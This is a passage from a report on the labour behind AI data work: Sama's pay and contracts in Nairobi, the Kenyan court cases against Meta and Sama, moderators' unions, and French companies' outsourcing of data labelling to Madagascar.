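The differences between people who only received training and the control group were small enough to be due to chance. People who also got a referral earned 37 per cent more than the control group, with a gain of 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. The gain must have been larger for those who got a job at Sama, since the average includes people who were referred but never hired.

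The referral group's earnings were 37 per cent higher, but much of the gain came from working 22 per cent more hours, so average earnings per hour were only about 12 per cent higher. This is what one would expect in a city where the main problem is finding steady work. It is also somewhat uncertain whether a referral raised monthly earnings more than training alone. If referrals made no difference to monthly earnings, a gap as large as the one between the two trained groups would still appear about 8 per cent of the time. The evidence for an effect on unemployment is stronger.

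Atkin and colleagues describe the pay as generous, at about $301 a month including benefits, or 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. This seems to contradict Perrigo's comparison with a receptionist because Kenya has different minimum wages for different occupations and places. A typical month at Sama was 198 hours (22 nine-hour shifts), so $301 a month comes to $1.52 an hour, the same as the receptionist's minimum. Whether Sama paid well therefore depends largely on which minimum wage one uses for comparison.

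The trial measured how a job affected the people who got it, compared with what else they could find in Nairobi, but not whether Sama's hiring reduced unemployment in the city. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Covid restrictions began. Control group incomes fell sharply then, while Sama's staff could work from home, but the gains were similar among people interviewed before the restrictions. Missing answers were a serious problem only in the midpoint survey, because people with jobs were harder to reach by telephone.

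The trial also gives some support to the theory that workers would move on to better jobs. Former Sama workers were still earning more than people it had never hired. However, Sama chose whom to employ, and presumably picked applicants who would have done well elsewhere. Muldoon and colleagues found less movement in 2023. Managers said staff often stayed longer than five years, against a target of three or four, and workers said outside jobs were scarce.

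### Short contracts and the bench

Muldoon and colleagues visited two Sama centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu in April and May 2023 for Fairwork, a research project that scores employers on pay and conditions. Sama had invited them and arranged most of the 46 interviews, which would normally favour the company, so they also spoke to current and former employees they had found independently. They did not study other firms systematically, but workers with experience elsewhere told them Sama was among the better employers.

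Sama's terms were still poor. Its own staff had calculated that a living wage in Kenya for 2022 was 27,469 shillings a month, but one labeller's payslip showed a basic salary of 23,805. A senior manager said that everyone reached the living wage once bonuses and benefits were counted. Senior staff also told the researchers that most contracts lasted a year, but most of the workers had contracts for one or three months, and a few for a single week. When a project ended, workers went "on the bench", waiting without pay, sometimes for months, until the company needed them again.

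Managers said there might be 1,000 people on the bench, 2,000 who had finished the training course and 40,000 who had applied. With so many people available, Sama could expand quickly for a client and shrink when the work ran out. Fear of the bench also kept people working. Shifts ran from eight in the morning to six in the evening with an hour of breaks, software recorded when workers were idle, and some came in unpaid on Saturdays to catch up on missed targets.

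Women at Sama described worse treatment. Some interviewees said that male managers demanded sexual relationships in return for jobs, and that managers moved pregnant employees to the bench shortly before they were due, to avoid paying maternity leave. Muldoon and colleagues heard such accounts at more than one centre, but their interviews cannot show how often this happened.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, a survey by the African Content Moderators Union and academic researchers, also found short contracts. Of the 63 people who gave a contract length, 15 said it was under three months, and 14 of these had worked for Sama. Some former Sama moderators may have taken part in both studies, so the two may not be fully independent.

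The union sent the questionnaire through its own network and got 81 replies. Of the respondents, 78 had moderated content, 67 were unemployed when they answered, and nearly everyone who gave a location was in Kenya. Former workers with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, and the paper does not claim that the sample represents the industry. Among those who answered each question, 38 of 62 said they worked more than eight hours a day, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up, and 56 of 63 complained of low pay. 47 of 58 reported earning $500 a month or less, compared with an average of $590 in Kenya. The paper gives 42 instead of 47, apparently because it left out the five who earned less than $100.

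After Muldoon and colleagues presented their findings, Sama raised all its labellers' base pay to the living wage, made 12 months the standard contract and stopped using the monitoring software. Fairwork's score for the company rose from 0 out of 10 in August 2023 to 5 in December. Colonial history may help explain why so many people in Nairobi would accept a one-month contract, but Sama could have offered longer ones, as it later did.

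### Moderators and labellers organise

More than 150 moderators agreed to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. The five members of its committee who helped write the survey paper had worked for Sama or Majorel, another contractor with moderators in Nairobi. All five have university degrees, and their demands include recognition of moderation as skilled work. Organising is difficult because a contractor can let a one-month contract expire without giving a reason. Many workers are also bound by strict confidentiality agreements, and 42 of the 63 who answered the question complained about them.

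The union and the researchers also mapped the industry, using company websites and the members' knowledge of firms that change their names. Of the 17 firms they found, six had headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe and two elsewhere. Ten had active operations in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries, but mostly served clients in North America and Europe. Data work is probably less widespread than the figure of 43 countries suggests, since a company may have offices in many countries but label data in only a few.

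Only three of the survey's respondents worked purely as labellers. Labellers in Nairobi set up the Data Labelers Association around the start of 2025. Joan Kinyua leads it, and its vice-president is Ephantus Kanyugi, the labeller who described outlining the wounds of dead people. The association campaigns for better pay, proper contracts and mental health care. It also represents people who work through online platforms, who share no workplace and often don't know who else does the same tasks.

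### Meta leaves and Sama closes

On 16 April 2026, Sama gave notice that 1,108 people in Nairobi would lose their jobs because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). These people were not moderating Facebook, though some coverage linked the layoffs to the moderators' lawsuits. According to Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site, Sama began labelling data for Meta in 2017, became its moderation centre for Africa in 2019 and left moderation in 2023. It then concentrated on labelling, which it still did for Meta, as WHIO also reported.

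At least some of this work involved Meta's smart glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that Sama's staff reviewed images and transcripts from people's use of the assistant. Workers said they had seen nudity, sex and bank cards, and that some of the people in the pictures did not know anyone was recording them. Meta paused the work after press reports, then ended the contract. Nobody has published how many of the 1,108 workers reviewed this material.

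Kenya's data protection office had confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating the glasses, and HapaKenya (2026) reported speculation that Meta was making a strategic retreat. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, said only that changes to clients' programmes are normal in the industry.

Vota, who in 2011 had recommended this kind of work as a way out of poverty, argues that donors and investors never considered the risk of losing a big client. The trial could not measure that risk either, because its participants left Sama one at a time and it took place while the company was hiring quickly for a large contract. Nobody knows whether experience at Sama is still worth much when more than a thousand people with the same experience look for work in one city at once.

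In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was closing down and selling its assets, and gave lawsuits as the reason (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Losing Meta as a client after nine years probably also hurt the company. After the liquidation, Sama may have little left to pay the former moderators who are suing both companies, so it matters more to them whether Meta is also liable.

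## Who answers for outsourced workers: the Kenyan court cases

The former moderators who are suing Sama and Meta signed contracts only with Sama. Meta set the rules for their work, but says it never employed them and that Kenyan courts have no power over it. The first claim dates from May 2022, and four and a half years later the courts have not made a final ruling on either point.

### Control without an employment contract

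A company that employs moderators directly owes them whatever local law requires, such as sick pay, a safe workplace and notice of dismissal. If it buys the same work from a contractor, the contractor signs the employment contracts and normally takes on these duties. The company can still write the rules, supply the software and set the targets.

In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya of Kenya's labour court described how this worked for Facebook's moderators in Nairobi. The Court of Appeal quotes the ruling at length in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024):

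| Part of the job | Who was responsible, according to Ongaya |
|---|---|
| The work itself and the software for doing it | Meta |
| Rules and operational requirements | Meta |
| Supervision through digital tools | Meta |
| Working out and funding each moderator's pay | Meta |
| Recruitment, training and personnel management | Sama |
| The office | Sama |

Judge Ongaya relied on written statements from witnesses whom nobody had cross-examined. Sama said that its own managers tracked the moderators and that Meta was only a customer. The judge complained that the companies had produced hardly any evidence about their relationship, not even the outsourcing contract. Sama mentioned another contractor between itself and Meta but did not identify it. The Court of Appeal later set the whole ruling aside.

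Accountability is even harder to establish for the Kenyan data workers whom Chinese AI firms recruit through WhatsApp groups. The researcher Payal Arora, quoted in The Decoder, says such recruitment chains make it nearly impossible.

European moderators face the same split between buyer and contractor. A small Spanish union is suing Meta and the Canadian contractor Telus over 2,062 layoffs in Barcelona, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The split is therefore not unique to former colonies, but a Spanish judgment is probably easier to enforce than a Kenyan one, because courts across the European Union enforce one another's judgments and Meta has a company in Ireland. Kenya has no such arrangement with Ireland or California. It has one with Britain, which has registered judgments from many parts of its former empire since 1920,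 but that would help against a British buyer and is little use against Meta.

### From master and servant laws to the 2010 constitution

Under English master and servant law, workers who quit before their contract ended could go to prison, while employers who failed to pay them usually owed only money. Britain abolished these penalties for workers at home in 1875. Kenya's colonial government introduced its own version of the law in 1906, which let magistrates fine or jail African workers for deserting, staying away or refusing an order. The kipande later made deserters easier to find.

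The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted a convention against such penalties in 1939, and colonial governments gradually gave them up. Independent Kenya passed its own Employment Act in 1976 and replaced it in 2007.

The moderators rely mainly on the 2010 constitution. Article 41 gives every person a right to fair labour practices and every worker a right to join a union, and the bill of rights binds private companies as well as the state. This gives the moderators a good reason to bring a constitutional petition instead of an ordinary employment claim. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, argues that a company that controls people's work can violate their rights even if it has no contract with them.

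Both sides could draw on law inherited from Britain. Meta's defence depends on privity of contract, the common-law rule that a contract binds only the parties to it. But Kenya's Employment Act also counts an employer's "agent, foreman, manager or factor" as an employer, and Nigeria's labour law has a similar phrase, which suggests a shared colonial origin. Ongaya used this definition to treat Sama as Meta's agent.

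The judge also drew on a 2006 English case in which the court found that a man supplied through an agency was an employee of Cable & Wireless, the company that once sold telephone lines to Barbados's data-entry firms. Majorel, the contractor that took over from Sama, argued that the case did not apply because Sama had accepted that it was the employer.

### Daniel Motaung's claim

Daniel Motaung came from South Africa to moderate Facebook posts at Sama in 2019, and lost his job after trying to organise his colleagues. His petition of 9 May 2022 accuses Sama and Meta of human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. The 16 remedies he sought for himself and other moderators include protection of union rights and an independent audit of Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks claims against companies.

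Sama replied that it had dismissed Motaung lawfully and that, as a foreigner living abroad, he had no right to bring the case. Meta asked the court to remove it from the case, arguing that it was a foreign business with no presence in Kenya and that the Kenyan constitution did not apply to it.

Mutemi answered that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, that Meta earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax, and that the harm had happened in Nairobi. She cited an Australian ruling that an American company did business in Australia because it had many online customers there. Meta's lawyer argued that a foreign company could trade in Kenya only after complying with Kenya's company law. Taken literally, this argument would let a company avoid a country's courts by not registering there.

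In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to drop Meta from the case, but held that Motaung needed permission to deliver the court papers abroad. That July, in *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023), the Court of Appeal declined to pause the case while Meta appealed. Motaung got permission in January 2024, twenty months after filing the case.

### The dismissed moderators' claim

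In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating Facebook, and Majorel prepared to take over. In March, 43 moderators sued Meta and both contractors, and the group later grew to about 185. They said the redundancies were retaliation for Motaung's case, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. They asked for their jobs back, damages and an end to their confidentiality agreements. They also alleged unfair pay, saying that moderators elsewhere earned $18 to $20 an hour, compared with about $2.20 in Kenya.

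Reports of how much the moderators want differ enormously. The Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives $1.6 billion, but this is also the size of the fund sought in a separate case about hate speech in Ethiopia, so the two may have been confused. Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* gives 25.9 billion shillings, or about $200 million. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators were asking for one million shillings each, less than $1.5 million in total, though this may be only part of the claim.

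Ongaya's interim ruling in June 2023 gave the moderators most of what they wanted. The judge called Meta their principal employer, extended their contracts, ordered psychiatric care and stopped Meta from moving the work to Majorel. Majorel later said that these orders had left it without moderation work and that it had made more than 200 of its own staff redundant.

The parties began mediation in August 2023, but it failed, and Mutemi accused the companies of stalling. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

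### Two judgments on one day

On 20 September 2024, the same three judges of the Court of Appeal decided both sets of appeals. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), they rejected Meta's attempts to get out of the two cases. They held that whether Meta did business in Kenya and whether it employed anyone were disputed questions of fact, which a court could settle only after hearing evidence at a full trial. Meta can therefore make the same arguments again and could still win on them.

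In their other judgment, the judges cancelled Ongaya's ruling and all its orders. In their view, Ongaya had in effect written a final judgment before the companies had a proper chance to contest the facts. They did not say that the conclusion about Meta was wrong, but it no longer has legal force.

Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* reports the finding that Meta was the "true employer" but doesn't mention that the Court of Appeal had set it aside. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the claimants, was more careful in 2023, writing that the ruling could upset the whole outsourcing model if the court confirmed it after a trial.

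The High Court gave a more concrete reason for hearing the Ethiopian case. In April 2025 it held that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because Facebook had a moderation centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Sama ran that centre, so a contractor's office might bring a foreign buyer within reach of Kenyan courts, although the reasoning would be weaker for a claim filed after the office had closed.

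### The wait for a trial

Meta then tried to take the moderators' case to the Supreme Court, and Justice Mathews Nduma refused to suspend the proceedings in the meantime. He was due to rule on further disputes on 12 February 2026 but postponed the decision. Kiana Arendse, one of the moderators, said the long case had made it harder to find work and support her family, according to Capital News' *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026).

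Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the court, which had joined the two cases, ruled in April that a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, must appear for cross-examination. She had denied in a written statement that Meta took part in hiring or dismissing moderators, and that its moderation system had surveillance features. The moderators say both denials are misleading. The court also summoned witnesses for Sama and refused to throw out Motaung's amended claim. The parties were then waiting for a hearing date.

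This is progress, because testimony on who hired, watched and dismissed the moderators is the evidence the Court of Appeal wanted. The delay is harder to attribute to colonial history. Ronconi found that former colonies where many settlers died tend to have strict labour laws and weak enforcement. Kenya looks similar, with a generous constitution but no judgment after four years. But appeals by well-funded companies took up much of that time, and such appeals would slow down a case in most countries.

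### The new claim over smart glasses

Muthoni (2026) reported in August, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, that a further 30 former workers had sued Meta and Sama. The newspaper calls them moderators, but much of the work they describe is labelling data for AI. A man identified as MAE says he labelled images and audio for Meta from 2017. He says his first tasks all involved sexual content, which was not in his job description. He later worked on material from Meta's smart glasses, which he says included bombings and gunfights. Sama dismissed him on 30 April 2026.

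The workers want the court to cancel their confidentiality agreements and declare that both companies violated their rights. One exit form required them to stay silent for five years. MAE calls the work forced labour, and the workers' lawyer describes "an exploitative employment and/or modern-day slavery regime".

They are also asking for 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, although 100 million for each of 30 people would be 3 billion. Either sum is far more than their lost wages. One Sama labeller, whose basic salary was 23,805 shillings a month, would need 350 years to earn 100 million. Most of the claim must therefore be for harm and violated rights. No ruling had been reported by late 2026.

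### Outsourced workers and unions

On 11 June 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of outsourced workers in general. Omelo and Nyarianya (2026), in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report that the Central Organisation of Trade Unions (COTU), Kenya's main union federation, said outsourced and casual workers may now join unions and benefit from collective agreements where they work. Eastleigh Voice's *COTU backs High Court decision allowing outsourced workers to unionise* adds that employers may not treat these workers worse than permanent staff.

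The constitution already let every worker join a union, so the collective agreements and the ban on discrimination may matter more. An agency cleaner at a Kenyan bank can compare her pay with that of the bank's own cleaners. Moderators and labellers in a contractor's office have no such colleagues if the buyer's permanent staff are all in California or Dublin. The judgment could still help them bargain with the contractor, but a contractor can pay only what its contract with the buyer allows.

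### The government and the buyer's liability

Kenya's government wants more outsourcing because the country needs jobs. About 35,000 people worked in the industry in 2025. The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Genesis that the number could reach 100,000 within three or four years with the right government support. Shortly before Sama's layoffs in 2026, the government announced a $10 million investment by another outsourcing firm, ADEC Innovations, that was supposed to create 2,000 jobs. Vellum's *Redefining labour in the age of AI* points out that Kenyan firms also compete with India and the Philippines.

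Lawsuits against a foreign client threaten this plan. In late 2024 the Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, sponsored a bill to make the outsourcing firm, not its client, answer for workers' claims. That December President William Ruto told a public meeting that the law had already changed and that nobody would be able to take the outsourcing companies to court again, but the proposal was still a bill. It is unclear whether Parliament has since passed it, but it had not ended the cases against Meta by April 2026. If it became law, it might not apply to events before it took effect, and the moderators could challenge it under the constitution.

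The government's concern is reasonable, because a buyer can move moderation to another country in months. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Meta was using moderators in Ghana, where some were preparing lawsuits of their own. But the bill would leave workers with a claim only against the contractor, and they may be unable to collect if the contractor goes into liquidation, as Sama did.

The Oversight Lab, a Nairobi organisation that Mutemi leads, makes a similar argument in a statement described by Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. The Lab wants compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and stricter regulation of outsourcing, because workers now end up pursuing a contractor while the company that buys their work keeps the benefit. COTU says private companies use outsourced staff as cheap labour.

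Kenya has options between exempting the buyers of data work and treating them as full employers. It could make them liable when a subcontractor fails to pay wages, as several European countries do with main contractors on building sites. Kenya's 2025 outsourcing policy is much milder. It proposes a "Decent Work Toolkit", according to Africa Practice's *Protecting workers in digital supply chains*.

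### The convention on platform work

If only Kenya made buyers liable, they could send the work to another country, so an international rule would be more effective. In June 2026 the International Labour Conference, the ILO's annual assembly, adopted the convention on platform work that the Philippine government has been considering. The draft that governments negotiated in 2025 included work done entirely online, so the convention could help someone in Nairobi who rates chatbot answers through a website. It is much less likely to help a moderator with an ordinary job at a contractor such as Sama, because it is about labour platforms.

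The convention also reaches only partly across borders. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them and normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one could take effect in mid-2027 at the earliest. If Kenya ratified it, it would have to protect platform workers within its borders, but would still have to enforce its rules against platforms based abroad. The United States, where most of the large buyers are, has ratified only 14 of the ILO's more than 190 conventions.

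## Madagascar: data work for French companies

France ruled Madagascar from 1896 to 1960, and French companies are now the main buyers of its data work. The Philippines also does most of its outsourced work for companies from its former ruler, the United States, but American companies buy office work from so many countries that this is weak evidence of a colonial tie. French companies buy much less overall, so their large share of Madagascar's business is harder to explain by size alone. In 2021 researchers interviewed 30 founders and employees at 22 AI companies in Paris and found that most of the data work went to Malagasy contractors, according to The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*. These companies may not be typical of French AI, but no other case in this field has such a direct link between a former colonial ruler and today's buyers.

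### A study of four countries

The interviews in Paris were the first stage of research on Madagascar, which is part of a larger comparison that had begun in France in 2018. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, describe data workers in four countries where people speak Spanish, Portuguese or French, because most earlier research had dealt with English speakers:

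| Country | Fieldwork | Questionnaires | Interviews | Main route to the workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 2020–22 | 283 | 19 | Two international labour platforms |
| Brazil | 2022–23 | 477 | 15 | International labour platforms |
| Madagascar | 2021–22 | 296 | 147 | Local companies |
| France | From 2018 | 909 | 90 | One platform in Paris |

The Malagasy interviews covered ten companies and included managers. The researchers looked for workers in companies there because few Malagasy people can afford an internet connection good enough for platform work at home. Some of the differences between Madagascar and the other countries are therefore differences between firms and platforms.

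En-Contact's *In Madagascar, call centre activity partly spared by protesters* (2025), an article in a French trade magazine, criticises some research on the Malagasy industry for relying on small samples. The main weakness here is how workers are selected. A random sample of 296 people would give percentages accurate to within about six points, but nobody has a list of Malagasy data workers to draw one from, and companies that let researchers in may treat their staff better than others do.

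### Graduates at the bottom of the chain

About nine in ten of the Malagasy workers were under 35, and 68 per cent were men. Three quarters had at least some higher education. Many saw data work as a first step into formal employment and hoped to find jobs closer to what they had studied.

Most of the data workers earned between €96 and €126 a month. For a 40-hour week, that comes to 55 to 73 cents an hour, roughly half of what OpenAI's lowest-paid labellers in Nairobi took home. About half of this pay was a performance bonus, so someone who usually earned €110 could count on only about €55. Casilli and colleagues compare this system to older ways of paying factory workers.

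The Conversation calls the pay tiny even by Malagasy standards, but Tubaro and colleagues found that it was similar to pay in other outsourcing jobs on the island, and workers in formal companies earned more than people in the informal sector. Workers complained mainly about the cost of living in Antananarivo, the capital. Wages had not kept up with inflation, and the pay was especially inadequate for people with children.

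Some of the companies were informal. A worker with a good reputation on an international platform might take on more tasks than one person could do and pass them to friends and relatives in a living room or cybercafe. Formal firms also passed work to informal ones when they were short of staff. The people who ended up doing this work had no employment contract and earned much less. Formal jobs came with an office, a computer and some legal protection. The Conversation reports that staff in formal firms were generally permanent, whereas Tubaro and colleagues write that contracts were often short because foreign demand fluctuated.

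Promotion was rare. Workers could move sideways, for example from labelling images to moderating content, and some became team supervisors. French clients kept close control of production, and foreigners held most management posts above that level, either at the client's office in France or as expatriates in Antananarivo. The Conversation puts supervisors' pay at eight to ten times that of ordinary workers, although two of the same researchers estimated elsewhere that a manager earned only about four times as much.

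### Data workers in France

French companies also use data workers in France. Casilli and colleagues put their number at around 260,000, including occasional workers. They do tasks that need a native speaker or local knowledge, such as voice recording. The researchers surveyed users of a Paris platform called FouleFactory, later Yappers, which accepts only residents of France.

Most of these workers were women, often with children, and almost two thirds were between 25 and 44. Two in five had a university degree. More than two thirds used the work to top up other income, which for women often came from a part-time job. More than one in five lived below the poverty line, compared with about one in seven people in France. Many clearly did the tasks because they were short of money, although platforms advertised them as an enjoyable way to earn a little extra.

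French buyers therefore look in both countries for people with few good alternatives. The alternatives are much worse in Madagascar, where companies can hire university graduates full time for about a tenth of the French minimum wage. Malagasy workers had one advantage in that they shared an office with colleagues they could ask for help. Most French workers did the tasks alone at home and had no contact with each other.

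### The people behind a shoplifting detector

Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023), in *The problem with annotation*, traced two French products from the customer back to Antananarivo. They interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups, whose names they changed. A French start-up gave them access to its workforce and funded the payments to interviewees, which is a reason for some caution about the findings.

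One of the companies, given the pseudonym AIView, sold software that was supposed to spot shoplifters through a shop's existing cameras. It advertised that the software used almost 5,000 cameras in more than 100 shops in France, Belgium, Britain and Australia. According to its website, an algorithm recognised gestures associated with theft and alerted the staff in real time.

In fact, people in Madagascar were watching. They saw each clip of six to eight seconds moments after the camera had recorded it, and had less than a minute to label it as a theft, something suspicious or an ordinary customer. Either of the first two labels sent an alert to the phones of shop staff. The annotators worked in shifts that covered nights and weekends. One supermarket manager, who received an alert every 30 seconds on the ground floor, asked AIView to stop treating shopping bags as suspicious.

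Le Ludec and colleagues call this AI impersonation, meaning that people do a job that customers believe software is doing. The researchers did not examine the software, but they suspect from the workers' descriptions that it could find people in the video but could not interpret what those people were doing. The annotators also labelled stored clips, which could be used to train a model, so AIView may have automated more of the service since then.

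The other product was an automatic till for canteens, and here software did most of the work. Its maker, which the researchers call Automatik, needed pictures of trays with every dish outlined and named. Staff in Paris wrote a guide to the labels. A team leader at a contractor in Antananarivo explained it to the annotators, who labelled the pictures, and more experienced colleagues checked the labels. When even the team leader was unsure about a dish, someone asked the Paris staff through a chat program, and they often changed the guide. The labelling never quite ended, because canteens kept introducing new dishes and plates.

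Automatik had considered Amazon's platform for such tasks but thought the quality was poor. Its chief executive preferred to work closely with people he called "almost-employees". As with Meta's moderators in Nairobi, the buyer directed the work and someone else employed the workers. A 2017 French law requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide to look for and prevent abuses at their subcontractors. The two start-ups had about 50 to 70 employees each, so the law did not cover them. Tubaro and colleagues suggest adapting such laws to cover small AI companies.

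Labelling accounted for only 1 to 5 per cent of the cost of an AI project. Doubling what Automatik paid for it would have raised the project's cost by at most 5 per cent. French start-ups could therefore afford to fund better wages in Madagascar, though the contractor would still have to pass the money on.

Workers can recognise a shoplifter without knowing French. AIView used three contractors in Madagascar and one in Indonesia, a former Dutch colony where very few people speak French. French is more useful for other parts of the job, such as following a guide that changes every few weeks or discussing an odd case with someone in Paris. The shared language makes Madagascar more convenient for French companies, but it isn't essential.

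### What France left and what came later

Madagascar had schools before French rule. British missionaries began teaching in Malagasy in 1820, and the kingdom that controlled most of the island made schooling compulsory in 1881. Colonial officials made French the language of government and of the better jobs. French kept this role after independence until 1972, when protesters brought down the first president. Many of them were students who objected to French influence on education. Later governments had state schools teach in Malagasy, then brought French back in the early 1990s.

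Nearly all the workers in the survey were young enough to have started school around or after that change. The foreign language was French because of colonial rule, but an independent government decided that these workers would study in it. Some had also learned it online or at the Institut français, which the French state runs. About a quarter of Malagasy people, some 8 million, speak French, while outsourcing employs a few tens of thousands at most. Speaking French is therefore not enough to get one of these jobs, and employers can choose people who also went to university.

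Most of today's French owners are newcomers. In the mid-1970s the Malagasy government nationalised banks and large French trading companies. It changed policy in 1989 and created export processing zones, at first for textiles. French companies began setting up there in the early 1990s to prepare texts for digital publishing. Call centres followed, and by the early 2000s firms on the island were also moderating content, cropping photographs and writing product descriptions for online shops. Contractors that already had French clients later added data work for AI to their services.

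According to a 2023 article in The Conversation, French people owned 26 of the 48 companies offering digital services in the zones, and Malagasy people owned only nine. The zones' tax breaks attracted foreign firms, as they did in Jamaica and the Philippines, but they were open to owners of any nationality. Language and existing contacts more likely explain why so many of the owners were French.

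France Télécom and its partners laid Madagascar's first undersea cable in 2009, almost half a century after the country's independence. It linked the island to Mauritius and to Réunion, which is still part of France. Cable and Wireless had a similar role in Barbados, but its network dated from the British Empire.

In Egypt, which Britain occupied from 1882, only about 3 per cent of people speak French. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed managers of three data companies in Cairo and found that small firms there worked for clients in China and the Gulf. The sample is very small, but the contrast with Madagascar is what one would expect if French buyers chose Madagascar partly because of language.

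The Conversation applies the term "colonial recall", which Jan Padios coined in writing about Philippine call centres, to former colonies that supply services to their old ruler in its language. Casilli and colleagues go further, calling the links between French-speaking Africa and French AI companies a "one-to-one replication" of colonial models. This description fits the direction of the trade and the nationality of the managers, but it fits the type of work and how workers are recruited less well. The colonial economy relied mainly on coffee, vanilla and other crops, and officials used forced labour for public works, whereas today's contractors hire graduates who apply for the jobs. The relationship is still very unequal. Madagascar ranks only 73rd among France's trading partners (French foreign ministry, Direction de la Diplomatie économique, *Fiche Pays*, 2025), so losing this trade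 would hurt Madagascar far more than France.

### Other French-speaking suppliers

Madagascar is a fairly small part of French-language outsourcing. Morocco, a French protectorate from 1912 to 1956, has about 150,000 people in the industry, and nearly 80 per cent of its call centre activity is for France, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Démarchage interdit en France* (2026). Tunisia, under French rule from 1881 to 1956, has about 250 call centre companies. allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026) reports that they earn 84 per cent of their revenue from France. Most of this work is phone calls, where fluent French matters more than in data work such as outlining dishes in images.

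Britain took Mauritius from France in 1810 and ruled it until 1968, but French remained in wide use. The island now has 975 outsourcing companies with more than 33,000 employees, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026). In September 2026 the American contractor Concentrix announced that it would close its site there, cutting 320 jobs. A union leader quoted in allAfrica's *320 employés menacés de licenciement* (2026) feared that other centres dependent on the French market would also close.

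Depending on one country makes these suppliers vulnerable to its laws. On 11 August 2026 France banned sales calls to people who had not agreed to receive them. The French parliament had good reasons to stop unwanted calls, but the Moroccans who lost their jobs had no vote on the ban. Within a month, a Moroccan union federation estimated that it had affected 10,000 jobs; the government had earlier put the number at risk at 40,000 to 50,000. The industry association said such calls made up less than 15 per cent of the work, or at most about 22,500 jobs if employment is in proportion. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Centres d'appels* (2026) notes that the ban began during the summer holidays, when most sales teams were not working, and that chatbots were already reducing demand.

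### The coup of 2025 and the threat from AI

In late September 2025, young people in Madagascar began protesting about power cuts, water shortages and corruption. At least 22 people died, and on 14 October the army took power. Colonel Michael Randrianirina became interim president and promised elections by October 2027, according to the credit insurer Coface. The deposed president, Andry Rajoelina, left with French help. In *Soutien de la France à l'exfiltration de l'ancien président malagasy*, the French member of parliament Le Gall asked the government why it had helped him.

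The immediate damage to outsourcing was limited. Protesters vandalised the premises of two contractors. Some companies cut production and had some staff work from home, while others got passes that let employees through police roadblocks and the night curfew. A manager at the French contractor OceanCall told En-Contact that protesters had probably spared the large call centres because these employers paid relatively well. Managers have a stake in that explanation, and shops may have been more tempting to loot.

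The industry was still hiring nine months after the coup. Newsmada's *Hetsika « Call center » sy « Digital »* (2026) announced a July event at which call centres and digital companies would recruit many young people on the spot. But employers in the export zones warned that month that 200,000 jobs were at risk, according to Newsmada's *Zone franche* (2026). Most of these jobs must be in textiles, because the figure is several times any estimate for outsourcing. allAfrica's *Madagascar: Secteur textile* (2026) reports that by December, textile exporters were falling behind other African countries because of poor infrastructure and expensive energy. Data companies also need reliable electricity, so the power cuts that started the protests may harm them more than the change of government does.

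Estimates of the industry's size are too rough to measure any effect of the coup. En-Contact put employment in large customer service centres at more than 23,500 in 2025 and suggested the true figure might be 35,000. Zama (2026), in the record of a round table for Malagasy people abroad, gives 15,000 jobs at about 200 companies. The gap is more likely due to different ways of counting than to a collapse within a year.

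Zama's participants were more worried about AI, which they expected to take over basic data processing and call centre work. Their figures came from India, the United States and worldwide outsourcing contracts, and do not show how many jobs Madagascar has lost. allAfrica's *Madagascar: Relation client* (2026) reports that speakers at an industry conference in October 2026 said Malagasy companies should offer clients more valuable services after thirty years of competing on cost. Barbados's investment agency had the same ambition in the 1990s. For Madagascar to achieve it, French clients would also have to give up some of the management and design work they now keep in Paris.

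## Venezuela, China and Finland: cases that colonial ties explain poorly

Spain ruled Venezuela for about three centuries, but Casilli and colleagues found that Venezuelan data workers serve clients mainly in the United States and only secondarily in Europe. Chinese companies send much of their data labelling to poorer parts of China, and companies in Finland have used prisoners for such work. None of these cases resembles the link between France and Madagascar, so they help test how much colonial ties explain.

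### Why Venezuelans joined the platforms

Oil made Venezuela one of the richest countries in Latin America in the 1970s, and the country had little reason to sell office work abroad. Computing services made up only 0.02 per cent of its exports in 2005–10, according to Tubaro and colleagues. Madagascar's contractors already had French clients when AI companies began looking for labellers, but Venezuela had almost no outsourcing firms.

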